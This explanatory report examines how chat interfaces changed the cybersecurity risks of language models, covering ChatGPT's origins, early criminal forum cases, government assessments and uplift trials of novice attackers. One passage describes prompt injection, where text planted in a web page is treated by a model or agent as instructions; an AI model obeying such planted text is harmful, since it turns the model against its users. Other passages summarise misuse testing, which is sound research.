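# How conversational interfaces change the cybersecurity risks of large language models

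## What changed when language models became chatbots?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. A conversational interface lets a person type a question to the model in a chat window, using ordinary language, then read the answer and ask again. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best-known interface of this kind, to the public on 30 November 2022. Programmers and researchers had been using OpenAI's earlier models for more than two years, mostly by giving them a passage of text or code to continue.

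The shift to chatbots matters for cybersecurity (the protection of computers, networks and data) because attackers write a lot of programs and messages. Social engineering means deceiving people to get into systems or obtain money. Its most common form is phishing, which uses fraudulent messages. Defenders also write, and they read even more, much of it other people's code. A tool that produces prose and programs on request can help either side. It can also harm its users, for instance if its code is faulty.

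### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

Developers build these systems in stages. In the first, pre-training, a model processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers that describe its internal connections, when the model makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The result is a base model, which has been trained only to continue text, not to follow or refuse instructions.

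*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that a user could give a task to GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, by putting examples in its input. To get a translation, a user typed several English sentences with their French versions, added one more English sentence and let the model continue. The examples steered the prediction without changing the model's parameters. The input had room for about 2,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), enough for 10 to 100 examples. On a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone and 71.2% with examples. A base model could therefore already use earlier text in its input, provided that the user knew how to write that input.

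A year later, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Codex is a code-completion model, which continues or fills in program code from a given beginning or description. They made it by training GPT models further on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. They then wrote 164 test problems, each with the opening line of a function and a description of what it should do, and counted a solution as correct if it passed automatic checks. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2%. The repeated attempts stood in for the way programmers revise their work, but Codex could not discuss what had gone wrong, so the user drew another sample and tested that. A version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, an assistant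 that suggests code while a programmer types.

In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said predicting the next word is "very different" from doing the task a user wants. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives the example of a prompt to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 produced a reasonable continuation of the text, a list of similar requests to explain gravity, relativity and the big bang. InstructGPT, a retrained version of GPT-3, began telling the story of people going to the Moon.

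*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps of the retraining. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers used these rankings to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the language model generated answers, the second model scored them, and the researchers trained the language model to produce answers with higher scores. The contractors preferred the answers of a retrained version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

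People may prefer a retrained model's answers even if the model has gained no new abilities. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the retraining as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to draw out. The small amount of computation involved is consistent with that description. Ouyang and colleagues report that pre-training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, while retraining the largest model took about 65, less than 2% as much.

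A model that follows instructions will also follow harmful ones. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method makes models "easier to misuse", and when they instructed InstructGPT to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of equal size. OpenAI concluded that its models would have to learn refusal, which means declining requests they have been trained to treat as harmful.

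ChatGPT combined these elements. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) said it had used the InstructGPT method with one main addition, which was that human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The company also tried to make the model refuse inappropriate requests, and added a separate filter for unsafe content. The result was a chatbot, or conversational assistant, which is a language model that its developer has trained and packaged to answer requests in a dialogue. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference between a model and its packaging with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software.

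### What the chat format offers, and to whom

The most obvious gain is that users can make requests in plain language. GPT-3 worked best for people who had learned how to write its input, and Copilot was useful only to people already writing a program. A chatbot requires neither skill, so this change most helps people with little training, whether a would-be criminal who cannot program or an office worker puzzled by a strange email.

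A chatbot can also use session context, the earlier messages in a conversation, when it answers a new one, which helps users whose first attempt fails. In the week after ChatGPT launched, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a security researcher at New York University, gave it a beginner's capture-the-flag challenge, an exercise in which participants find a hidden string on a deliberately vulnerable system. CyberScoop's *ChatGPT shows promise of using AI to write malware* reports that the first answer was right except for a miscounted number of characters. It took an expert to spot the error, but when Dolan-Gavitt told the model to look again, its second answer was correct.

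Users can also ask a chatbot to explain what a piece of code does or why a step failed. This helps learners of every kind, including junior security analysts. According to *In Review*, published by the security company Trend Micro in February 2023, aspiring criminals gain an even more natural way to learn. But OpenAI warned at ChatGPT's launch that it sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers. Learners are poorly equipped to notice these errors.

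Refusals are meant to protect potential victims. They can also hinder security professionals, because legitimate and malicious software do many of the same things, such as opening network connections and encrypting files. OpenAI acknowledged from the start that ChatGPT would still sometimes comply with harmful instructions.

Finally, user accounts help providers and the investigators they share information with. Conversations run through the provider's computers, where its staff can read them and cut off a customer. Providers publish some of what they find in threat reports, which here means any report by a provider or security firm on misuse it has detected. All of this predates chatbots. OpenAI already monitored its API, the connection through which other companies' software sends text to its models, for misuse, and it reviewed applications before they went live. ChatGPT brought it into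 direct contact with far more people, including honest users who might type in confidential material.

The provider can no longer see how a model is used once people run it themselves. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and use them outside its developer's control. Such models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year in late 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

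### Trend Micro's test of context

Trend Micro's researchers could compare ChatGPT with its predecessor, Codex, because they had tested Codex a year earlier. For *Codex Exposed*, from January 2022, they gave Codex an assembly-language version of "Hello, World!", a beginner's exercise that prints those words on the screen. Assembly language is a notation close to the processor's own instructions. Codex explained the program in detail and described how to compile it. The researchers then deleted the words "Hello, World!" from the code, which stopped it working. Codex still explained it as "Hello, World!", apparently drawing on a tutorial. Next, they added a counter that ran up to 100 and asked Codex to translate the code into another programming language. It produced "Hello, World!" again. They concluded that Codex was matching patterns and did not understand what the code did.

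In 2023 the researchers gave ChatGPT the working program, asked for an explanation, and then submitted a slightly altered copy. This time ChatGPT identified the difference and said that the new version would not work. The researchers also submitted only the altered copy in a new session, and there ChatGPT made the same mistake as its predecessor. It took the copy for a correct "Hello, World!" program and explained the number 10 in the code as if it were the 9 that selects the printing function. Without this second test, the first answer would have looked like real progress in understanding code.

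The fresh session makes the test useful because the researchers kept the model and the faulty program the same and removed only the earlier messages. When those messages included the correct version, the error could be found by comparing the two texts. Finding it without the correct version requires knowing what the instructions do, and ChatGPT failed at that. The missing knowledge therefore came from the user. Someone with a working program could use the conversation to find the fault in a broken copy, while someone with only the broken copy got a confident but mistaken explanation.

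It is also unclear whether this advantage required a chatbot. Trend Micro noted that GPT-3 could not make such a comparison unless the user supplied the earlier code again, but it reported no result from pasting both versions into a single GPT-3 input. If GPT-3 had found the error that way, the benefit of chat would have been convenience, since the session keeps the earlier material available without any effort by the user. That convenience can matter a good deal when the user does not know which material the model needs.

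The test used only one short program, and OpenAI's announcement warned that ChatGPT's answers could change when a user repeated or rephrased a question, so the test does not show how often ChatGPT would have missed the error. The conclusion about understanding is also dated. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems reliably completed some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour.

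### Interface, model and users changed together

Comments from people who knew the technology suggest that much of ChatGPT's effect came from the chat window. In December 2022, CyberScoop described ChatGPT as a revolution in how users interact with a model, not in machine learning itself. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the investment firm a16z that the company's API and ChatGPT offered "fundamentally the same technology", with perhaps a small difference from the human feedback. OpenAI adapted ChatGPT from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022.

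GPT-3.5 was newer than the GPT-3 and Codex models that most before-and-after comparisons use as their baseline, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the chat interface from those of the newer model. Instruction training adds to the difficulty because it changes the model's parameters but mainly makes existing abilities easier to reach, as one would expect an interface to do.

The number of users also grew. For most of the InstructGPT project, OpenAI picked its API customers from a waitlist, whereas ChatGPT was free. According to an account of the launch quoted by Willison (2023), OpenAI employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people tried it within five days. ChatGPT passed 100 million monthly users in January 2023, according to Gergely in *Inside OpenAI*. If phishing increased after that, the cause might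 be better text, easier access, or simply that many more people, including criminals, had the tool.

Few experiments separate these effects. The best comparison comes from ordinary programming. In *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 243 people solved coding tasks for 35 minutes with autocomplete suggestions, a chat window or no AI. Autocomplete and chat used models from the same families. Within a given family, people performed about equally well with either, but they rated chat as significantly more helpful. Users' enthusiasm is therefore not reliable evidence of what chat does for their work.

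Security researchers want to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. The study has two weaknesses as a measure of uplift. The group without AI took 400 seconds per task and participants with GPT-3.5 models took 78 seconds less, but nobody was allowed to search the web, so the time saved probably overstates uplift. More seriously, everyone had to pass a simple programming question to take part. This excluded people who could do nothing with an autocomplete tool, for whom chat might make the greatest difference.

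Conversation can make a model perform worse. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) simulated users who either gave a complete instruction at once or revealed their needs over several messages. Across six kinds of task, performance averaged 39% lower in the longer conversations. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to a breakdown in the interaction between user and model rather than a lack of ability, and they reduced it by adding a component that rewrites the user's messages as one explicit instruction. This effect of the interface favours people who know precisely what to ask for, since an expert can avoid it by writing a full specification, which a novice often cannot do.

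The same difficulty in establishing cause affects any judgement about which dangers are new. An amplified threat is a known kind of attack that AI makes cheaper, faster, more frequent or available to more people. In 2023, Trend Micro gave the example of phishing in Japan, where the language barrier had long hindered foreign criminals and a fluent chatbot would lower it. Showing amplification requires knowing how common the attack was before and ruling out other causes of the increase. A new threat is an attack or weakness that did not exist, or was not feasible, before these systems. One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material that a model reads, such as a web page, and the model treats it as instructions. This weakness probably comes more from training models to follow instructions than from the chat interface, because the attack exploits a model's tendency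 to follow instructions in the text it reads. It becomes more dangerous in an agent, a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out steps itself and react to the results.

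## What did security researchers expect before and just after ChatGPT?

In May 2020, when few people had access to a language model, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI devoted part of the GPT-3 paper to how criminals might misuse one. They treated risk as security analysts usually do, as a combination of how likely an attack is and how much harm it would cause. They reasoned that a good text generator could help with any harmful activity that depends on writing, such as phishing, spam or disinformation, because many of these schemes are short of people who write well enough.

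To judge how likely misuse was, the researchers monitored forums and chat groups where people discuss computer fraud and malware (malicious software). The release of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, had prompted much discussion of misuse in 2019. Since then, the researchers had found less experimentation and no successful misuse, and discussion tended to follow press coverage. State-backed groups do not discuss their operations in public, so the researchers consulted professional threat analysts, who had noticed no change in those groups' operations since GPT-2. The analysts doubted that language models were worth a large investment, because nobody had shown convincingly that the models wrote much better text than existing methods, and techniques for controlling the content were at an early stage.

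Poor control also limits how much labour a model can save. Brown and colleagues imagined a disinformation bot that writes nonsense 1% of the time. Its operator would have less writing to do, but someone would still have to filter the messages. They suspected that researchers would eventually build models consistent and steerable enough to interest attackers more. The instruction training behind ChatGPT was a step towards such models, and would have been even without a chat window.

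### Codex under test, 2021 and 2022

In July 2021 Chen and colleagues tested Codex on attackers' tasks. They concluded that Codex models, as they stood at the time, "do not materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development" because they were no more efficient or effective than conventional tools.

Codex was poor at writing complete malicious programs, though it could write parts of them, such as code that encrypts all the files in a folder. It was worse at finding security flaws than even rudimentary scanners, which compare a program with a list of rules, and it did not give a better or faster result in any test. But Chen and colleagues expected more capable models to excel at finding flaws that such scanners miss, where the mistake depends on what the program is for. Codex also had no advantage over ordinary language models in writing the false stories used in phishing. This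 means that training on code did not help, but leaves open how much an ordinary language model would help.

The researchers saw one possible exception in malware that keeps changing its own code while doing the same job. Antivirus software often works by recognising code it has seen before, and a model that answers the same request differently each time could keep producing new variants. They thought usage limits and monitoring could manage this risk in the near term but might work less well as models improved.

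The researchers also returned to the forums and found no references to using language models for malware, although people there were enthusiastic about training models on code and automating programming. That enthusiasm centred on freely available models, and Codex was not freely available. The lack of references may partly reflect how few forum members could try OpenAI's models.

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) later described the method behind this work. It came from safety-critical engineering, where analysts list hazards and rate each by probability and severity. Engineers know how most safety-critical systems fail, but nobody knew this about code-writing models, so the team started by measuring what Codex could do. Codex could handle two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more. It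 also did badly when a program had to run several processes at once or when the solution was spread over several modules. Whether the code was right often depended on a single word in the request.

These limits support the 2021 judgement, since useful malware often has several parts that must work together and a beginner is unlikely to find the right word. But the capability tests measured how Codex performed for a user who knew how to specify software, so the team had to infer what an inexperienced person might do with it.

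There was little evidence from outside OpenAI. In *On the malicious use of large language models like GPT-3*, Fernick (2021), writing for the security firm NCC Group, complained that the 75-page GPT-3 paper used the word "security" only once, as an analogy. Fernick asked whether such models could write exploits, programs that take advantage of a particular flaw, and answered "we don't know". The essay was purely theoretical, partly because of the legal and ethical barriers to testing attacks on a system that someone else owns. The complaint is a little hard on Brown and colleagues, who had spent time on malware forums, but it is fair in that they reported no test of whether GPT-3 could write attack code in their misuse analysis.

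In 2022, Trend Micro researchers ran outside tests of Codex, posing as a novice hacker. They first asked for a program that secretly records what a victim types, but the answer was too literal to be useful. When they made the request more precise, Codex began adding other features typical of spyware, such as taking screenshots. The researchers thought a beginner might learn something from these additions, though they had appeared by chance. Code for an attack on a payment company's accounts worked as a proof of concept but needed more development for real use. The researchers also asked for an imitation of the company's login page that would send data to criminals. Codex instead produced a page that looked nothing like the original and connected to the company's genuine servers.

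Trend Micro concluded that experienced criminals already had better tools, made for their own needs. Because Codex could answer the same request in different ways, checking and repairing its code might take more work than doing the job by older means. For newcomers, however, it was an interesting platform on which to start and to improve. (The researchers also counted phishing pages among the things Codex could usefully produce, which is hard to square with the login page.)

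OpenAI and Trend Micro largely agreed about what Codex could do. They differed about beginners because OpenAI asked whether the model beat existing tools, while Trend Micro also asked what a person might learn from using it. Codex could teach beginners something even if existing tools worked better. But Trend Micro relied on professionals imagining what a novice would do, so it was guessing about what novices would learn.

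### The first two months of ChatGPT

Nineteen days after ChatGPT's launch, three researchers at the security company Check Point published *OpwnAI* (Ben-Moshe, Gekker and Cohen, 2022), which warned that easier code generation could help less-skilled attackers "effortlessly launch cyber-attacks". They showed that AI could produce the stages of an attack, from a phishing email aimed at a particular victim to a program for controlling the victim's computer. However, they were security researchers who knew what each stage required and could tell when an answer was wrong.

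The company then looked for real criminals. Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023), published on 6 January, describes three cases from underground forums.

- On 21 December a forum member posted an encryption script, said it was the first script they had ever written, and confirmed that OpenAI's software had helped to finish it. The analysts called it a hodgepodge of functions. With its errors fixed, it could potentially have become ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.
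- On 29 December another member posted a basic program for stealing files, which ChatGPT had helped to write. It sent the stolen files without protection, so that third parties might have got hold of them too. This person had shared malware before and seemed to be showing less technical members what ChatGPT could do.
- On New Year's Eve a third member showed how to use ChatGPT to build an online market for illegal goods. The code in the post fetched current cryptocurrency prices.

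Check Point Research called the tools "pretty basic" and thought it too early to say whether ChatGPT would become a favourite of criminals. It also wrote that some of the cases clearly showed that many cybercriminals using OpenAI's tools had no development skills at all. Three posts are too few to support a claim about "many", and the company described only one of the three authors as technically limited. That author was also an established criminal who sold stolen databases and access to companies' networks. A chatbot that can program may be most useful to people who have criminal skills but lack programming skills.

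The encryption script helps to separate the effect of the interface from that of the model. Chen and colleagues had found in 2021 that Codex could easily write code to encrypt a folder of files, so this ability was at least 17 months old. Now a self-described first-time programmer could use it through a free service that took requests in plain language. This is more consistent with easier access than with a more capable model, though it is only one case and rests on the author's own account.

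The well-known security writer Bruce Schneier reached a similar conclusion in *ChatGPT-Written Malware* on 10 January (Schneier, 2023). He wrote that the code "isn't that good, but it's a start", and thought it mattered because it gave new capabilities to "script kiddies", or unskilled hackers.

A larger search followed on 26 January. *I, Chatbot* (2023), from the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, reports roughly 1,582 references, on criminal forums and other restricted sites, to malicious uses of code from ChatGPT. The figure is a count of mentions, not of programs or attacks, and in most of the threads about malware people speculated without sharing anything that worked. The company's analysts believed that most participants were not technical and hoped to get information from more experienced members.

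Much of the code that did appear resembled public code, and the analysts expected most antivirus products to catch it. Some of it did less than advertised. One member's bot for inflating play counts on a music site was a script that made a single elementary request to the site. The analysts suspected that other members were selling worthless "ChatGPT malware" to beginners who could not tell the difference. Forum members also used news stories about ChatGPT malware, including coverage of Check Point's findings, to build their reputations. Brown and colleagues had noticed the same link between press attention and forum talk three years earlier, and by 2023 forum talk was also prompting press coverage.

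Recorded Future concluded that ChatGPT lowered the barrier to entry because it gave examples and tutorials to people who might not know where to start. In the short term, it rated criminals with little technical knowledge as a more serious threat than states. Its analysts, who knew malware well but had limited experience with ChatGPT, reproduced some of the malicious code. They also asked ChatGPT for phishing emails and found none of the language errors that often give such messages away.

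The two companies' findings overlap, since both include the same file-stealing program and encryption script, which should be counted only once. Forum posts are also a poor sample of criminals, because they favour people who want attention and miss those who keep quiet. Such posts kept increasing for a while. According to Hackread's *Dark Web Posts Expose ChatGPT Abuse Plans*, the security company Kaspersky observed nearly 3,000 posts about abusing ChatGPT and similar tools during 2023, with a peak in March. OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, that month, which may have contributed to the peak.

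### Three government assessments

Government agencies began to publish on ChatGPT in February. CSA (2023), the monthly bulletin of Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, drew on press and industry research, including Check Point's and Recorded Future's, so it offered more judgement than new evidence. It divided an attack into four stages (preparing it, getting in, staying in, and doing damage) and gave each of ChatGPT's abilities up to five stars for how much it helped at each stage. ChatGPT's use as a learning aid got three stars for preparation but only one for damage. Writing phishing messages got three for getting in, and writing malicious code got no more than two at any stage. The ratings are probably less precise than they look, since an annex, which the agency labelled "completely unscientific", had ChatGPT explain the stars by reference to film robots.

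CSA's reasoning is more useful than its star ratings because it deals directly with conversation. CSA was impressed that ChatGPT remembered earlier questions and built on them, which it compared to talking to an expert whose answers keep getting better. It expected novices to gain most, because they could ask how to use a security tool instead of working through manuals and videos, and could get help with a faulty program without asking on an underground forum, where someone might report them. But it thought most novices would lack the expertise to use the resulting code in a real attack, since every network is different and a basic script may not work. The agency described the coding ability as mostly a proof of concept "for now".

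On 14 March the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on protecting their systems, published *ChatGPT and large language models*, a post by two of its technical directors, David C and Paul J. They saw a "low risk" of a lesser-skilled attacker writing highly capable malware. They argued that a language model's answers look convincing whether or not they are right, so the model helps experts, who can tell the difference, and mainly with simple tasks. For complex malware, an expert would find it easier to start from scratch than to correct the model's attempt, and a beginner could do neither.

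They were more worried about two other uses. An attacker who had entered a network and did not know how to proceed could ask a chatbot for advice and get something like a search result "but with more context". The advice might help the attacker use an unfamiliar technique, but it might also be wrong in a way that led to faster detection, and the provider would probably keep a record of the question. The other use was phishing in the victim's own language, which would help attackers with strong technical skills but weak language skills. In both cases, the chatbot would supply something the attacker lacked, but the attacker would still need to be able to do the rest.

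Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023), published two weeks later on 27 March, had the most alarmed tone of the three. It presents the results of workshops at the European Union's police agency, where specialists in organised crime, cybercrime, terrorism and other fields tried out criminal uses. Riehle, in *The Impact of ChatGPT on Law Enforcement*, describes these sessions as tests of how ChatGPT responded to potentially criminal cases. Europol kept a longer version of the report for police use, so the tests are hard for outsiders to assess.

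Europol acknowledged that everything its experts got from ChatGPT was freely available online, but thought the danger came from the conversational format. A person who knows nothing about a type of crime can ask a simple question, then ask follow-up questions until the general advice becomes specific steps. Europol called this "explorative communication" and expected it to let people learn about a new field much faster than a search engine would, since a search engine leaves them to find and summarise the material. It also thought that even basic tools gave someone without technical knowledge a start in cybercrime.

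No other assessment from these months gives the interface so large a role, and the claim is plausible. But the workshops were full of specialists, who know which follow-up questions to ask and notice when an answer goes wrong, and Europol reported no comparison with people using a search engine. Europol also listed two problems that OpenAI had warned of at launch, plausible-sounding errors and sensitivity to wording, and both cause more trouble for beginners than for experts.

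Europol's workshops had used GPT-3.5, and its staff tried the same uses again after GPT-4 came out. All of them still worked, and some of the harmful answers were more advanced. Both models answered through a chat interface, so the improvement presumably came from the model rather than the interface. In its strongest remark about beginners, Europol also pointed to the model's abilities, calling GPT-4 "an invaluable resource" for a criminal with little technical knowledge because it was better at understanding code and correcting errors.

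### Why the conclusions differed, and the charge of hype

The agencies' assessments, "low risk" and "an invaluable resource", differ mostly because the agencies were answering different questions. David C and Paul J were asking about highly capable malware. Europol was asking about any useful step into crime, including fraud, and described ChatGPT's programs as still quite simple. It is consistent to believe that a chatbot will help a beginner make something crude but not something sophisticated.

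The sources also disagreed partly because they used different comparisons. In 2021, OpenAI compared Codex with existing tools and found no advantage. Europol and Recorded Future compared ChatGPT with what a beginner knows unaided and found a large advantage. Neither comparison alone measures uplift, because real beginners have search engines, tutorials and ready-made tools but do not always use them well.

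Searches of online forums found no mention of malware written by language models in 2021, but a great many by January 2023. The chat interface and free access probably contributed to the increase, since the code itself was so simple. Publicity also contributed, and OpenAI and the security companies may have been watching different forums, which would make the comparison less reliable.

The assessments agreed most closely about phishing. Brown and colleagues had named it in 2020, and both security companies and all three agencies expected ChatGPT to help attackers with it. One reason may be that anyone can tell whether an email is fluent by reading it, whereas malware has to run on someone else's network to show that it works. But none of these assessments measured whether more people would fall for the messages.

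By March some practitioners were disputing the warnings. In Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Gut Check*, Jeffrey Wells, a partner at the consultancy Sigma7, called the threats "massively overhyped". He argued that criminals had little reason to write malicious code with ChatGPT when they could use existing malware or hire someone, and that the excitement was drawing scarce staff and money away from more immediate dangers. Nathan Hamiel of Kudelski Security, who agreed with the NCSC, added that ChatGPT could not test whether its code worked and sounded equally confident whether or not it did.

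Patrick Harr, chief executive of the security company SlashNext, replied that calling ChatGPT low risk was "like putting your head in the sand", because it was only the start. He wanted the industry to develop AI defences. As a security vendor, he had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but his point about timing was sound, since Wells was describing a technology "still in its infancy". OpenAI's tone had also changed since the Codex paper. According to Dark Reading, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told an audience that month that the models were getting better at writing code and could be used for cyberattacks.

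Wells had the stronger argument about malware in March 2023, because code that antivirus software would recognise is a poor substitute for tools that criminals can already buy. The argument is weaker for phishing, where each message has to suit its target and language, and weaker still for advice during an attack, which is harder to buy ready-made. It also depended on the models not improving. David C and Paul J had written that the balance between writing malware with a model and correcting the model's mistakes would shift as models improved. The dispute centred on beginners, but nobody had yet compared how far one group of them got with a chatbot and another with only a search engine.

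## Does a chatbot's help make an unskilled attacker capable?

An uplift study can test experts' 2023 predictions about unskilled attackers. Researchers give all participants the same tasks, let a randomly chosen group use an AI model, and compare the results. Meta, which develops the Llama models, published a small hacking study of roughly this kind in 2024. RAND, an American research organisation, followed in May 2026 with a larger trial for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Neither study showed that a chatbot helps people complete attacks, but neither was large enough to rule out a considerable benefit for novices.

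### How an uplift study works

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be keener or more skilled than people who don't, and might have done better even without it. When chance decides who gets the AI, these differences tend to even out, so the researchers can attribute most of the remaining gap in results to the AI.

The basic measure of uplift is how much AI raises the share of people who finish a task. If 30% finish with their usual tools and 48% finish when they also have AI, the uplift is 18 percentage points. Uplift can be negative, since a chatbot may waste people's time. Companies do not always use the word this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes standards for these trials, notes that OpenAI has used "uplift" for the improvement of one model version over another, a figure that involves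 no users.

The comparison group needs the tools an attacker would otherwise have, especially a search engine. Without them, the study would compare a chatbot with people's unaided memory, and a decent textbook might produce just as much uplift.

According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, researchers often let the comparison group use the internet but not AI. It is becoming harder to keep AI from this group, because search engines now include AI-written material and participants can open a chatbot at home after a session. If they do use AI, the study will underestimate how much it helps. Suppose AI raises the completion rate by 18 percentage points, and a fifth of the comparison group secretly uses it and benefits equally. The comparison group's rate then rises by 3.6 points, and the study finds a gap of only 14.4.

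Testing the model alone is much cheaper than measuring uplift directly, but uplift can be hard to infer from the scores because different tests can give conflicting results. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) reports that the model answered more security questions correctly than its predecessor but did no better on 40 capture-the-flag challenges.

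Neither score involves a user, who would have to know what to ask, judge whether the answer is good and carry it out. The scores also don't show what people could have done without the model, since a search engine might have answered the same questions. Amazon also had its own security staff try to get Nova Premier to write malware and find undiscovered software flaws. This tested the model's safeguards and its abilities when used by experts, but it could not measure uplift because there was no comparison group.

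Some researchers estimate uplift from scores anyway. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) does this for nine kinds of attack, using human experts and language models playing the part of experts to estimate how much uplift a given score implies. A trial in biology suggests that such estimates could be badly wrong. Language models do well on biology tests, yet *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found no significant benefit from AI when 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

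### Meta's study of Llama 3

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Meta's researchers of whether Llama 3 405B, a large open-weight model, would help human attackers who used it through a chat window. The participants were 62 Meta employees who volunteered. Half were experts in offensive security, which means breaking into systems to test them. The other half had technical jobs but no security expertise, so even the "novices" were a good deal more skilled than the general public.

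Everyone spent an hour on a simulated attack without Llama, but could use search engines. They then spent an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty and were encouraged to use Llama. The researchers divided each attack into phases, such as exploring the network and identifying a weakness, and recorded how many phases people completed and how long they took.

With Llama, novices completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer and saved less than two minutes per phase. Neither difference in completion was statistically significant, because individual results varied so much, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their study could detect only large effects. No novice finished all the phases of an attack, with or without the model. Novices said that the work took less mental effort with Llama and that they felt they learned faster. The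 experts' opinions were mixed, and one said the AI was as bad at these exercises as they were.

The study's main weakness is that every participant worked without Llama in the first hour and with it in the second. Participants could apply what they had learned in the first hour, which would make the model look more useful than it was. Novices also had more to learn from an hour's practice than experts did, so practice alone could explain why novices improved and experts did not. Other problems would make Llama look less useful than it was. Some participants may have had to hurry in the second hour because it ran into meetings, and some were reluctant to interrupt Llama's long answers because they wanted the observers to have the complete text. Starting half the participants with Llama would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the model. The study is decent evidence that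 Llama 3 did not transform anyone's abilities, but weak evidence about smaller effects.

### The RAND trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a RAND trial with 157 participants, about half of whom had access to AI. Different people worked with and without AI, so the order of the two conditions could not affect the results. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and used several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

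Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of questions that follows an attack from beginning to end. The tasks covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). They ranged from novices to fairly advanced technical users, some with a background in cybersecurity.

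AI's estimated effect on completing a whole chain was generally not statistically significant at any skill level. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

A gain of 18 points can fail a significance test because small groups differ a good deal by chance. Suppose for illustration that 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and that about half of them finished. The standard error, the usual measure of chance variation, is then √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) for each group's completion rate, or about 8 percentage points. For the difference between the two groups, it is √2 times as large, or about 11 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 22 points, so an observed gain of 18 points would be compatible with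 anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 40.

Whether a gap is statistically significant depends on the completion rates as well as the size of the groups. If 10% had finished without AI and 28% with it, the margin of error would be about 17 points, so the same 18-point gap would just reach significance. With completion near 50%, a study would need about 120 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 18 points. That total of about 240 is more than the number of people in RAND's trial.

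It is even harder to show that novices gain more than technical participants. Novices gained 18 points and technical participants gained 5, but the 13-point difference combines the chance variation of four groups. With 40 people in each group and completion near 50%, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 31 points each way. Aguirre and colleagues rightly describe their evidence on this as limited.

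The benefit could still be large. If a roughly symmetrical interval around 18 points includes zero, it must also include gains of up to at least 36 points, which would be alarming. The most reasonable reading is that chatbots of 2025 probably helped some novices with an easy exercise, by an amount the trial could not estimate precisely, and left almost everyone unable to complete a hard one.

AI helped novices most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to continue. This fits a 2023 guess by Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, which rated ChatGPT as far more useful for learning and preparation than for the later stages of an attack. General explanations help most with the first steps, since later ones depend on the details of a particular system. But if few novices reached the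 later questions, the trial had little chance of detecting any help there.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences were not significant either, and they include only people who finished. If AI helped some slower novices finish who would otherwise have failed, their times would raise the AI group's average, and the measured speedup would understate the true one. Refusals also reduced the measured speedup by slowing some participants, and an attacker using an unrestricted open-weight model would meet fewer of them.

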